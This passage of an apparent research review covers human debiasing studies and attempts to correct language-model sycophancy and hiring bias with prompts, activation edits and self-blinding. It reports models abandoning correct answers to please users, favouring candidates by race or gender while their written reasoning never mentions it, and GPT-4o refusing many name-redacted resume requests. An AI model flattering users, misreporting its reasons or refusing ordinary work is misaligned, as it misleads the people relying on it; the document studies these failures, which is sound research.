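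Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students learned a "trick", which is to look for evidence against whatever hypothesis they are given. This would help with the racing decision without changing the wider habit of favoring what one already believes. The students' written reasons only partly fit this suspicion. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 versus 2.07 on average) but not significantly more arguments against it, even though the game teaches players to look for contrary evidence. Sellier and colleagues caution that the students may have written their reasons to justify a choice they had already made.

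The training may simply have made people more cautious. Withdrawing from the race was both correct and safe, and trained students were less confident in their choices. The effect of training remained after adjusting for confidence, but confidence is an imperfect measure of caution. A second case in which racing was the right decision would have better distinguished caution from reduced bias. A test of sycophancy needs some users who are right for the same reason.

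### How large is an effect of 0.26?

The largest synthesis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), covers 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies whose results on committing biases could be pooled, the average effect was $g = 0.26$ (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

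Hedges' $g$ expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can combine tests with different scales:

$$g = J \, \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{control}} - \bar{x}_{\text{trained}}}{s}.$$

Each $\bar{x}$ is a group's average bias score, $s$ is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and $J$ is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate the difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a $g$ of 0.26 means that the average trained student is less biased than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

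This makes Sellier's result look less exceptional. By the usual conversion between odds and standard deviations, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations would lower the share of people choosing to race from 72% to about 62%. Converted the same way, the confidence interval runs from 67% to 56%, which includes the observed 59%. The much larger figures from Morewedge's experiments are not comparable, because they measure changes within the same people, with no untrained group to subtract.

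Even 0.26 may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every study to have an unclear or high risk of bias (here, flaws in design or reporting that could distort its result), and they found some risk of publication bias. A pooled average also cannot show how long an effect lasts. The researchers leave open whether better scores on the targeted tasks lead to better decisions outside the classroom.

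Two members of the team write in a blog post, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge through education", but Morewedge and Sellier both reduced it. The training method may explain part of this conflict. The same post reports that games worked better than lectures, and in several of the studies Korteling and colleagues reviewed, a game reduced confirmation bias while a video on the same subject did not. The breadth of the term may explain another part, since "confirmation bias" covers everything from choosing which card to turn over in a logic puzzle to reading only newspapers one agrees with. Training could easily improve the first without changing the second.

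*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a 15-minute lecture followed by a group exercise. The analysts assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government. Complete results came from 56 of them, over half of all those in the country, and from 116 master's students. After the training, both groups showed less confirmation bias on questions about national risks and on general ones, and the analysts improved about as much as the students. The study does not show whether the improvement lasted.

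The exercise was the same racing case that Sellier had used as a hidden test. The second test covered a different subject, floods, but participants took it in the same session and knew what the session was about. The study also had no untrained group. Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest that such training would improve national risk analysis, but they rely on Sellier's study for evidence that it carries over from the classroom to the field.

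### Six months later, with aliens

The longest follow-up concerns a different bias, the causal illusion, which is the belief that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated, for example that a remedy cured a cold that would have gone away anyway. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) tested a 90-minute lesson on 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools, with whole classes randomly assigned to have the lesson before or after the test.

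The instructors began the lesson by handing out metal rings that they falsely claimed improved physical and mental performance, and had the pupils try them in badly designed tests. About 90% of the pupils said that the ring worked at least a little. The instructors then revealed that it did nothing and explained what a fair test would have required, above all a comparison with what happens without the ring.

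For the test, pupils played doctors who decided, for each of 40 patients, whether to give a new drug. Patients recovered 75% of the time with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Pupils who had taken the lesson gave lower ratings than those who had not (effect size 0.48). In a second problem the drug did work, and the two groups gave similar ratings, so the lesson had not just made pupils doubt everything. The racing case did not include a check for this.

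Six months later, the researchers retested 257 of the pupils, along with 96 from the same schools who had never had the lesson. This time the pupils played scientists injecting hostile aliens to make them harmless. The effect size was 0.27, and the researchers calculated that about half of the original effect remained. The lesson's effect on the pupils' behavior had faded more than its effect on their ratings. To find out whether a drug works, one should give it only about half the time. Right after the lesson, pupils who had taken it gave the drug in 53% of cases, compared with 66% for those who hadn't. In the alien task, they gave the injection in 60% of cases, compared with 66%.

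This is the best evidence that a debiasing effect can last for months, but it also shows substantial fading. It is hard to tell how much of the loss is due to time, because Martínez and colleagues changed the delay and the story together. Some pupils may have remembered the lesson but not seen that it applied to the alien problem. The comparison also slightly favors the trained pupils, who had all done the drug version of the task before, while the others were new to it. And the alien problem has the same structure as the drug problem, with a yes-or-no treatment and a rating at the end, so it is closer to the training than a real decision would be, such as whether to buy a miracle ring.

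### Implicit bias, where the relapse is clearer

The evidence of relapse is much more direct for implicit bias, an automatic association between a social group and good or bad qualities. Researchers usually measure it by how quickly people sort faces and words into categories. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine short interventions meant to weaken implicit racial preferences. All nine reduced these preferences immediately, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later.

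Implicit measures such as the sorting task can also make a debiasing procedure look successful when it has little effect on behavior. Forscher and colleagues (2019) combined the results of nearly 500 studies and found that many procedures shifted implicit measures a little but generally changed behavior very little. The shifts in the measures did not explain the behavioral changes that did occur.

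These results can't be assumed to hold for training against confirmation bias or causal illusions. The racing case and the drug task let people stop and apply a rule they remember, such as asking what happens without the treatment, while a speeded sorting task leaves little time for that. The interventions were also mostly brief, with nothing like the hour of practice and feedback in Morewedge's games. The study design does carry over, since Lai and colleagues could show a relapse only by retesting people after a delay and comparing them with an untreated group.

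Many organisations that run implicit-bias training do not check whether its effects last or carry over to new situations. *Investigating the Road to Equity*, a review in medical education, found that researchers typically judged faculty training by surveys before and after the session. It found no study that followed the teachers over time to see whether the training had led to lasting change or to fairer outcomes for students.

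## Does time pressure bring trained-away errors back in people?

Psychologists distinguish intuition, which is fast and takes little effort, from deliberation, which is slow and needs attention. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for the two. The business students with the racing case and the pupils testing a drug had time to deliberate. Training may have improved only the deliberation of those who avoided the error, so that the wrong answer still came to mind first but they noticed it and overrode it. Or it may have improved the intuition itself, changing which answer came to mind first.

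A deadline tests whether debiasing changed people's intuition or taught them to correct it, because deliberation takes time. People who still have to correct a wrong first answer should give that answer when rushed, while people whose intuition has changed should be right with or without a deadline. Researchers have usually assumed that debiasing teaches correction, which would limit its value, since many everyday decisions leave no time to deliberate.

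### A brave person among 996 businessmen

In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) tested the two hypotheses on base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when a description points the other way. In one problem, K is picked at random from a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, and K is brave. Participants must decide whether K is more likely to be a businessman or a fireman. Many people choose fireman because bravery fits the stereotype.

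To see why this is wrong, suppose that 90% of firemen and 30% of businessmen are brave (both figures are invented). The group then contains 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 brave firemen and 0.3 × 996 = 298.8 brave businessmen, on average. The probability that a brave person from this group is a businessman is

$$\frac{298.8}{298.8 + 3.6} \approx 98.8\%.$$

There are 249 businessmen for every fireman, so "fireman" would be the better answer only if firemen were more than 249 times as likely as businessmen to be brave. A few descriptions are that informative. For example, a pregnant person is a woman, however few women the group contains. Boissin and colleagues avoided such cases by using words only moderately associated with a group, such as "brave" and "strong".

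For each problem, participants read the names of the two groups, spent two seconds memorising a pattern of four crosses in a 3 × 3 grid, and then saw the description. When the numbers and the two options appeared, they had three seconds to choose. Earlier tests had shown that people need about that long just to read the text and click. Remembering the pattern also uses up attention that deliberation would need. Participants then picked out the pattern from four alternatives, saw the same problem again and gave a second answer, with no deadline and nothing to memorise. Psychologists call this the two-response method. The researchers discarded trials in which someone missed the deadline or chose the wrong pattern, about 16% of the total.

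The training took less than five minutes. Fifty people worked through three more problems at their own pace, and after each one they read the correct answer, the common wrong answer and a plain explanation of why the numbers outweigh the description. A control group of 51 people solved the same three problems without the explanations.

| Group | First answers correct, before and after | Second answers correct, before and after |
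|---|---|---|
| Trained | 27.0% → 75.3% | 53.5% → 86.3% |
| Control | 39.6% → 45.8% | 59.6% → 70.2% |

First answers improved by 48.3 points with training and by 6.2 points without it. The control group started ahead, so regression to the mean may explain a little of the trained group's larger gain, but the 42-point difference is far too large for it to explain fully.

After training, people's second answers were more accurate than their first ones by 11 points, down from 26.5. This gap would have grown if training had taught people to correct themselves. Boissin and colleagues also found that, in the trained group, trials with two correct answers became more common by 48.0 points, while trials with a wrong first answer followed by a correct second one became less common by 15.8 points. Of the 29 trained people who improved, 14 had mostly been correcting themselves before the training and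 mostly got the answer right at once afterwards. These 14 had relied on something like an override, which a few minutes of explanation made largely unnecessary.

A companion experiment covered the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one alone. Most people who are told that Emery has studied robotics and likes AI think he is more likely to be both a cashier and a computer hacker than to be a cashier. This is wrong because everyone who is both is also a cashier. With a five-second limit, the trained group's first answers improved by 44.4 points from 15.9% correct, while the control group's improved by 2.5 points from 15.4%.

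### Lucky guesses and learned tricks

Trained people might have done well by learning a trick, such as choosing the opposite of whatever seems right. Boissin and colleagues could check this because in half of the main problems the stereotype and the numbers pointed to the same answer, as with 996 firemen and 4 businessmen. Anyone using the trick would get these problems wrong, but 96% of first answers to them were correct.

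Guessing is harder to exclude when there are only two options, since a guess is right half the time. The group's earlier study, *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021), is stronger on this point because participants typed in a number. It used versions of the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost \$1.10 together and the bat costs \$1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat \$1.10 and the total \$1.20.

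Participants had eight seconds to give their first answer and again had to remember a pattern while doing so. People without a time limit typically need more than 30 seconds to solve the problem correctly. In the second of the two main experiments, the share of first answers that were correct rose by 45.7 percentage points from a starting 8.3% among the 47 trained people, and by 6.1 points from a starting 5.2% among the 43 controls.

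People can get this problem right with a trick, which is to halve the first number that comes to mind. Boissin and colleagues therefore added a problem in which a bat and two balls cost \$2.60 and the bat costs \$2 more than the two balls. The tempting price for one ball is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30 cents. The right answer is 15 cents, because the 60 cents left after subtracting \$2 pays for four balls. First answers to such problems improved by 22.7 points with training and 6.4 points without it. So at least some people had learned more than halving, although the gain was only half as large as on the standard problem. The halving answer tended to become more common only among people whom the training had not helped.

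### Two months later

Boissin and colleagues invited the trained participants back after two months and gave them new problems of the same types.

| Problem and number retested | Answer | Before training | Right after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates, 34 of 50 | First | 28.2% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
| | Second | 52.9% | 87.0% | 80.6% |
| Conjunctions, 41 of 46 | First | 13.5% | 63.0% | 42.7% |
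| | Second | 4.6% | 62.9% | 34.4% |
| Bat and ball, 34 of 47 | First | 6.4% | 57.8% | 40.0% |
| | Second | 12.3% | 66.4% | 51.5% |

First answers kept roughly 60% of their improvement on all three problems. That is good retention for a few minutes of training, but losing the other 40% or so is a substantial relapse.

On base-rate problems, time pressure did bring back some of the errors two months after training, an effect that doesn't appear in the overall averages. Right after training, second answers, given with time to think, were only 10.5 points better than first answers, given under a deadline. Two months later the gap was 21.8 points, nearly the same as before training. With time to think, people had lost little of what they learned, but under the deadline they again got about four problems in ten wrong. The pattern isn't general, since on conjunction problems people did slightly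 worse with more time, and on the bat-and-ball problem the gap hardly changed. Boissin and colleagues did not test whether the base-rate gap had widened, and with 34 people the increase could be partly chance.

Dropout probably did not distort the base-rate results much. Before training, the people who dropped out had scored about as well as those who came back. Right after training, those who came back had scored 76.5% on their first answers, close to the 75.3% for everyone trained.

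The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers invited back only trained people, and no untrained base-rate group remained because they had shown the controls the explanations at the end of the first session. Some of the remaining improvement may come from having seen such problems before. Practice alone had improved the controls' first answers on base-rate problems by 6.2 points. Even if that whole effect lasted, it would account for only about a fifth of the 30.6-point improvement that the trained group still had.

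A second round of training brought first answers on base rates back to 75.6%, about where they had been after the first round. It did little for people who had not benefited the first time, although some of them began to answer the bat-and-ball problem correctly. *Boosting debiasing*, by Franiatte and colleagues, tested 120 adults on all three kinds of problem. Most gave correct first answers after one session, and a second session within the week helped nearly everyone else. The effects were still present two months later. *Adieu Bias* (Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) also found the immediate improvement in first answers among 147 French speakers given problems in French. The finding therefore holds in more than one language and on more than one puzzle, but these studies come from overlapping teams, so a replication by unrelated researchers would add more than another from the same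 group.

### Fast but narrow

The training had no detectable effect on anything much different from the training problems. Boissin and colleagues included neutral base-rate problems, in which the description favours neither group. In one, Person T is young and comes from a group of 996 girls and 4 boys. Trained people improved no more than controls on these problems. This may not mean much for the second answers, since people with time to think usually solve such problems anyway. Still, the result suggests that the training taught people to prefer the numbers over a conflicting stereotype and did not make them better at using numbers in general.

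Training on base-rate problems did not help people with conjunction problems, or vice versa. Neither kind of training helped with a trick question about a race, in which a driver who passes the car in fifth place is now fifth, not fourth. Bat-and-ball training did not help with the race question either, or with ordinary arithmetic problems about forks and knives. The 2022 experiments could easily have missed a small effect, because each person solved only one or two problems of each untrained kind after the training, but they would have detected anything close to the 40-point gains on the trained problems.

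A different kind of brief training, the three-question course in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, did carry over. It improved scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test-2, a set of trick questions that includes the race problem. The course ends by telling people to rely on reflection in the next task, which could help with almost any trick question, but presumably only when they have time to reflect. Boissin and colleagues suggest in the 2021 study that training intuition may have narrow effects because an intuition links one kind of problem to one kind of response. If they are right, a trained intuition works under time pressure but helps with fewer problems than a habit of checking one's answers.

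Nobody has shown that the trade-off is unavoidable. Boissin and colleagues kept their explanations short and did not use analogies or other methods known to help people transfer what they learn. Longer teaching also seems to have lasting effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports reduced bias at least 16 months after a college class.

### Old beliefs in educated people

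Research on science education seems to point the other way. Children believe that the sun goes around the Earth and that plants are not alive, and school teaches them otherwise. Shtulman and Valcarcel summarize their view of what happens to the old beliefs in the title of their 2012 paper, *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*. Occidental College's *science fact or fiction* quotes Shtulman's conclusion that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" the earlier beliefs.

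The 2012 study gave 150 college students 200 statements to judge as true or false, according to Scientific American. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", have the same answer in science and in childhood intuition. For others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", the two conflict. Students were slower and less accurate on the statements where science and intuition conflict.

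An earlier report, *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), describes a smaller version of the experiment, with 65 students. On fractions, students were right about 90% of the ordinary statements and 74% of the conflicting ones, such as "1/13 is greater than 1/30", where the larger denominator suggests the wrong answer. They also took 0.6 seconds longer over the conflicting ones. Accuracy was lower for conflicting statements in all ten subjects. Among correct answers alone, students were still reliably slower on conflicting statements in nine of the ten.

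The wrong answers are weak evidence that a corrected belief has come back, because some students may never have given it up. Students were right about only 47% of the conflicting statements on evolution, which is no better than guessing. The slow correct answers are more informative, since those students mostly knew the science. They suggest that something competes with the right answer, as one would expect from an override, but they don't show a relapse because the answers are still correct. Some of the delay may also come from unfamiliarity. The researchers matched the statements for length and structure, but "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" is a less familiar idea than that steel is denser than foam.

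Results from professionals are harder to explain as a failure to learn. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite an experiment by Goldberg and Thompson-Schill in which Yale biology professors, who surely knew that plants are alive, were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals.

*Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) comes closest to showing actual errors returning. Teleological explanations explain things by their purpose, for example that trees exist so that animals have shade. Physical scientists reject such explanations of nature, but accepted more of them under time pressure. *The Psychologist* reports that academics in the humanities showed the same effect and accepted no more than the scientists. Both groups accepted fewer than college students.

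The comparison with the humanities makes it doubtful that scientific training suppressed the scientists' errors. Long education of any kind may have done so, or whatever leads people to become academics. Nobody had tested the scientists as children, corrected this error and tested them again, as a debiasing study would.

Brain imaging provides some indirect support for suppression. Brault Foisy and colleagues (2015) scanned physics experts and novices while they dealt with the common misconception that heavier objects fall faster. The experts showed more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex associated with inhibition, the holding back of an unwanted response. The team concluded that the experts still had the misconception and were inhibiting it. However, the same areas are active in many demanding tasks, so the scans alone are not enough to tell what the experts were inhibiting, or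 whether they were inhibiting anything. Disabling the suspected inhibition would be a better test, but it is hardly practical in people.

### What a deadline can detect

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Boissin and colleagues counted right and wrong first answers, whereas much of the evidence from science education concerns how long people take to answer correctly. A person could give the correct answer within three seconds but still take longer to do so because they are tempted by the wrong one.

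Boissin and colleagues propose a mechanism that would produce this, though they call it speculative. On their account, the problem about Person K prompts two intuitions at once, one from the stereotype and one from the numbers, and the stronger one determines the first answer. Training strengthens the second intuition. It does not need to weaken the first, and the explanations aren't meant to, since participants are told that firemen are probably braver than businessmen. This would also explain how a few minutes could be enough, because adults already know that large groups supply more members than small ones and only have to be shown that this matters here.

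An error that returns only under a deadline is good evidence that someone depends on a slow correction, provided they can still solve, in the same time, equally wordy problems that don't invite the error. Otherwise, they may simply not have finished reading. A correct answer within three seconds rules out a slow correction, but the person may still be using a fast, well-practised one, or may still have the faulty intuition alongside a stronger one. Limiting the reasoning a language model may write before it answers has a similar weakness, because the model may correct the error before it writes anything.

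*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* raises the further concern that fast answers that seem logical may come from matching surface features of a problem. The paper proposes training as a test, because teaching people logic should change their judgements if they are responding to logic and have little effect if they are only matching. In Boissin's experiments, the harmless and neutral problems rule out the crudest forms of matching, but not a narrower rule, such as going with the larger group whenever a description seems to favour the smaller one.

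Researchers could test whether a stereotype survives training by making it stronger. Boissin and colleagues deliberately chose mild descriptions and extreme numbers, so the trained intuition only had to outweigh a weak stereotype. They could keep the three-second limit and replace "brave" with a description that fits firemen much better than businessmen, but less than 249 times better, so that "businessman" is still correct. If the stereotype has kept its old strength, trained people should start choosing "fireman" again as the description gets stronger.

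## What few-shot examples change and what they leave in place

People take some of their debiasing training home with them. Two months after a few minutes of explanation, Boissin's participants had kept roughly 60% of the improvement in their first answers. A language model keeps nothing from the worked examples in a prompt, because they change its activations and not its weights. (Prompts that developers add during training are a different matter, since training can store their effects in the weights.)

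Few-shot examples therefore can't remove a failure from a model, but a company can send them with every request. Their usefulness then depends on how broadly they correct the failure while they are in the prompt.

### How examples steer a model

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In 2024, Todd and colleagues found that a small set of heads carries a summary of whatever task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Suppose the examples pair words with their opposites, as in "hot : cold". For each head $j$ in layer $\ell$ that belongs to this set $A$, the researchers average the head's output at the last token over many such prompts. They add up the averages $\bar{a}_{\ell j}$ to get a function vector $v$, and then add $v$ to the model's running activations $h$ on a prompt that has no examples:

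$$v = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar{a}_{\ell j}, \qquad h' = h + v.$$

Given only "tall :", the altered model tends to continue with "short". Hendel and colleagues had described a similar idea, the task vector, in 2023. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers take task vectors directly from the model's activations, without first selecting attention heads.

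Both kinds of vector turned out to be limited in scope. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they tend to be active only at key tokens, such as the colon just before the answer. The researchers also could not get function vectors to work in Google's Gemma 3 models.

If one vector can replace the examples, perhaps the examples mostly determine which of its existing skills the model uses. Min and colleagues found evidence for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They gave the examples random labels, so that a positive film review might be marked "negative", and performance barely dropped on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The set of possible labels, the kind of text and the format mattered more. Apparently the models could already classify reviews and only had to identify the task.

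Min's result is best read as a finding about familiar tasks with familiar labels, because models also learn things from a prompt that they could not have known beforehand. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses a test in which labels such as "foo" and "bar" stand for positive and negative. Their meanings are reassigned for every question, so a model that ignored the labels in the examples could only guess. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that small transformers have separate circuits for recognising a known task and for matching content within the prompt.

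Few-shot examples against sycophancy might teach the model a rule about users' opinions, or they might just make the conversation look like an exam, a format it already handles well. In the second case, the fix should weaken as conversations look less like exams.

### Curing agreement with users

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* reports an experiment that put three or eight worked examples before each test question. In the examples meant to reduce sycophancy, a user suggests a wrong option and the model reasons its way to the right one. Few-shot prompting reduced sycophancy by 13.4 percentage points on average, more than any other existing method the researchers compared with their own. But the test questions had the same form as the examples, multiple choice with the user's opinion attached, so the experiment doesn't show whether the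 reduction extends to other formats.

Shapira and colleagues tested instructions rather than worked examples. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered correctly on its own, and counted how often it abandoned its answer under different kinds of influence. One fix was a system prompt that discouraged sycophancy and asked the model to reflect. For comparison, they also set to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers.

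| What the user does | No fix | Instruction | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| States or hints at a wrong belief, standard wording | 57.4% | 21.8% | 37.5% |
| Does the same in close paraphrase | 57.6% | 29.5% | 40.3% |
| Does the same in everyday phrasing | 54.2% | 27.0% | 35.7% |
| Wants a certain answer to be right | 57.7% | 4.3% | 38.7% |
| Objects after the model has answered | 84.7% | 25.1% | 48.6% |
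| Gives a reason for the wrong answer | 89.7% | 79.2% | 55.4% |

The instruction worked better than the change to the weights in every row but the last, where it hardly worked. A second, more assertive instruction did even worse there, at 89.5%. The user's reasons were weak, and in one template the user merely asserts that the wording of the question rules out the other choices. Setting the weights to zero prevented 30% to 43% of the failures in every row, while the instruction prevented 12% to 93%, depending on the row. A developer who tested only the standard wording would choose the instruction without learning that it hardly works in the last row.

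Some of the apparent improvement also came from models resisting suggestions in general. Shapira and colleagues had reliable sources, such as textbooks and experts, make the same suggestions as the user, and half of these suggestions were correct. When a fix made a model less likely to follow users, it usually made the model less likely to follow the reliable sources too. For the four frontier models, which they corrected with prompts, the two drops had a correlation of 0.87. Setting the weights to zero had the same side effect, so the problem isn't limited to prompts.

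### Hiring decisions with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied a different failure, unequal treatment of job applicants. Earlier researchers had found that a simple anti-bias instruction could get rid of it. Karvonen and Marks gave models more than a hundred real resumes, changing only the name and other markers of race and gender, and had them decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a several-paragraph statement of fair hiring principles.

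In the simple test, the prompt contained little besides the instruction and the resume. In the realistic test, the researchers added a company's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the results with Meta as the company. Each figure is the interview rate for Black-named candidates minus the rate for White-named candidates with the same resumes, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

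| Model | Simple test | Realistic test | Realistic test, internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The racial gaps in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, grew from about 1 point or less to between 6 and 9 points. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were mostly smaller, although GPT-4o already favoured women by nearly 4 points in the simple test. Whenever a bias emerged, it favoured Black and female candidates. The bias persisted when the researchers deleted the diversity language on Meta's careers page, which they had suspected was the cause. Other models may have the opposite bias, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the direction of racial bias had reversed across model generations.

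No instruction was consistently the best. With the sternest warning about legal consequences, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points, the smallest of the four, but Gemini's was 10.8. The models' explanations did not help reveal the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

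The percentage-point gap grew sixfold from the simple test to the realistic one, but this overstates how much Mistral's preference for Black-named candidates grew. Mistral recommended 87% of all candidates in the simple test, which leaves little room for a gap, and only 40% in the realistic one. Odds are a fairer comparison. A Black-named candidate's odds of an interview were about 1.2 times those of a White-named candidate in the simple test and 1.6 times in the realistic one.

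Acceptance rates may also explain a result that Karvonen and Marks found surprising. Gemini's racial gap vanished when it had to write out brief reasoning before deciding, and returned when the prompt also told it to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Its acceptance rate was 49% without reasoning, 87% with reasoning, and 47% with both reasoning and the top-10% instruction. Reasoning may have made Gemini fairer, or it may have led Gemini to accept so many candidates that any remaining bias no longer produced a gap.

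The internal edit works on the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks first ran each model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders. The difference between the average activations for two groups gave them a direction, which they rescaled to a vector $u$ of length 1. They then found the point $b$ halfway between the two groups along that direction. When the model reads a real resume, the edit moves every activation $v$ to that midpoint:

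$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u.$$

The term $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction. The edit gives all candidates the same value along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers apply it for race and for gender, at every token and in every layer.

The edit generalized well beyond the data used to produce it. It reduced the gap on real resumes and in a test where the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black school. In that test, Mistral's average gap was 7.6 points with the anti-bias instructions alone and about 1 point in the other direction with the edit.

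Karvonen and Marks write that the remaining bias is always below 2.5%, but this is true only of averages over the four instructions. With one instruction, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with the edit, compared with 3.6 points without it. Opposite gaps also cancel out in the averages. Mistral's average racial gap is −0.6 points, but the four gaps behind it have an average size of 1.9 points. Gemma-3 12B also recommended 67% of candidates with the edit and 53% without it, so the edit changed more than the treatment of race and gender. The edit still worked much better than the instructions alone. Like the instructions, it does not change the weights and works only while it is applied.

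### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

All the rates that Karvonen and Marks tabulate come from prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so they don't show whether the instructions reduced the bias in the realistic test a little or not at all. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) measures gender bias with and without such an instruction, in Japanese. Five models scored resumes from 1 to 10, and the same resume scored 0.16 points higher with a woman's name than with a man's. When the prompt told the models to disregard name and gender completely, the gap was 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant change. The researchers tried only one wording, so a better one may exist.

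Removing the name eliminated nearly the whole effect, because the male and female versions of the prompt were then identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that had a placeholder instead of a name, and a resume without a name can still reveal race through details such as the alumni networks in Karvonen and Marks's test.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, applied a stricter test to instructions by checking whether a model decides as it would have if it had never seen the information. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling the models not to discriminate somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but it moved individual decisions further from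 those the models made without seeing race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 to 4.85 on a log-odds scale, and it was 9.24 when the model was asked to answer as if it didn't know the person's race and gender.

A similar problem occurred with sycophancy. GPT-4.1 tended to side with the user in personal disputes, and when the prompt told it not to, it sided against the user instead. A test that counted only undeserved agreement would have scored this as a success.

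The models did much better when given the answer of a second copy that had seen only a redacted version of the case. On the decisions about people, both models mostly adopted this blind answer, and no significant group bias remained. In the disputes, some sycophancy survived because the models were more likely to accept the blind answer when it favoured the user. Changing the input also seems to help with ordinary sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes earlier work in which turning the user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. These methods leave the tendency in place and only withhold what triggers it.

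### Where the prompt reaches further than fine-tuning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models often generalise better from data in a prompt than from fine-tuning on the same data. The hiring and sycophancy results might suggest instead that prompts are a narrow fix and that fine-tuning would generalise better. The researchers either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, and then asked questions that required an inference.

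One set of facts describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed a certain film. The test gives the description and asks for the name. The model was almost always right with the data in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it then preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question was. Putting the data in the prompt also worked better than fine-tuning when the model was tested on syllogisms about nonsense words (all glon are yomp, all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp) and, by a smaller margin, on reversed comparisons between nonsense words.

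The advantage has exceptions. In a larger network of invented facts, the prompt helped very little with categories for which the data gave only one fact. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some tests with the prompt than with fine-tuning. When the researchers added a model's written inferences from the data to the training set, fine-tuning improved greatly and in many cases beat the prompt.

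So a fix in the prompt may generalise further, while it is there, than ordinary fine-tuning on the same material. This favours few-shot examples, but it may not extend to failures like sycophancy. Lampinen and colleagues invented their facts so the model would have no earlier beliefs about them, whereas an example against sycophancy has to compete with an established tendency. They also gave the model whole datasets, or large parts of them, rather than three or eight examples. A closer test would put several hundred of Wei's professor examples into a prompt, fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same examples, and try both on users who argue back. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that prompt-based fixes fail on unfamiliar inputs is mostly about instructions, and worked examples might do better.

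### Considering the opposite

For people, the nearest equivalent of a corrective prompt is a reminder to consider the opposite. Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) found that an anchor had less influence on people who had to think of arguments against it. Similar prompts for models have had mixed results. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes asking models to restate the anchor before answering. Anchoring fell on all five test items, although it rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3. The effect was not significant, but it could hardly have been with so few items, since all five would move in the same direction by chance with probability $2 \times 0.5^5 \approx 6\%$.

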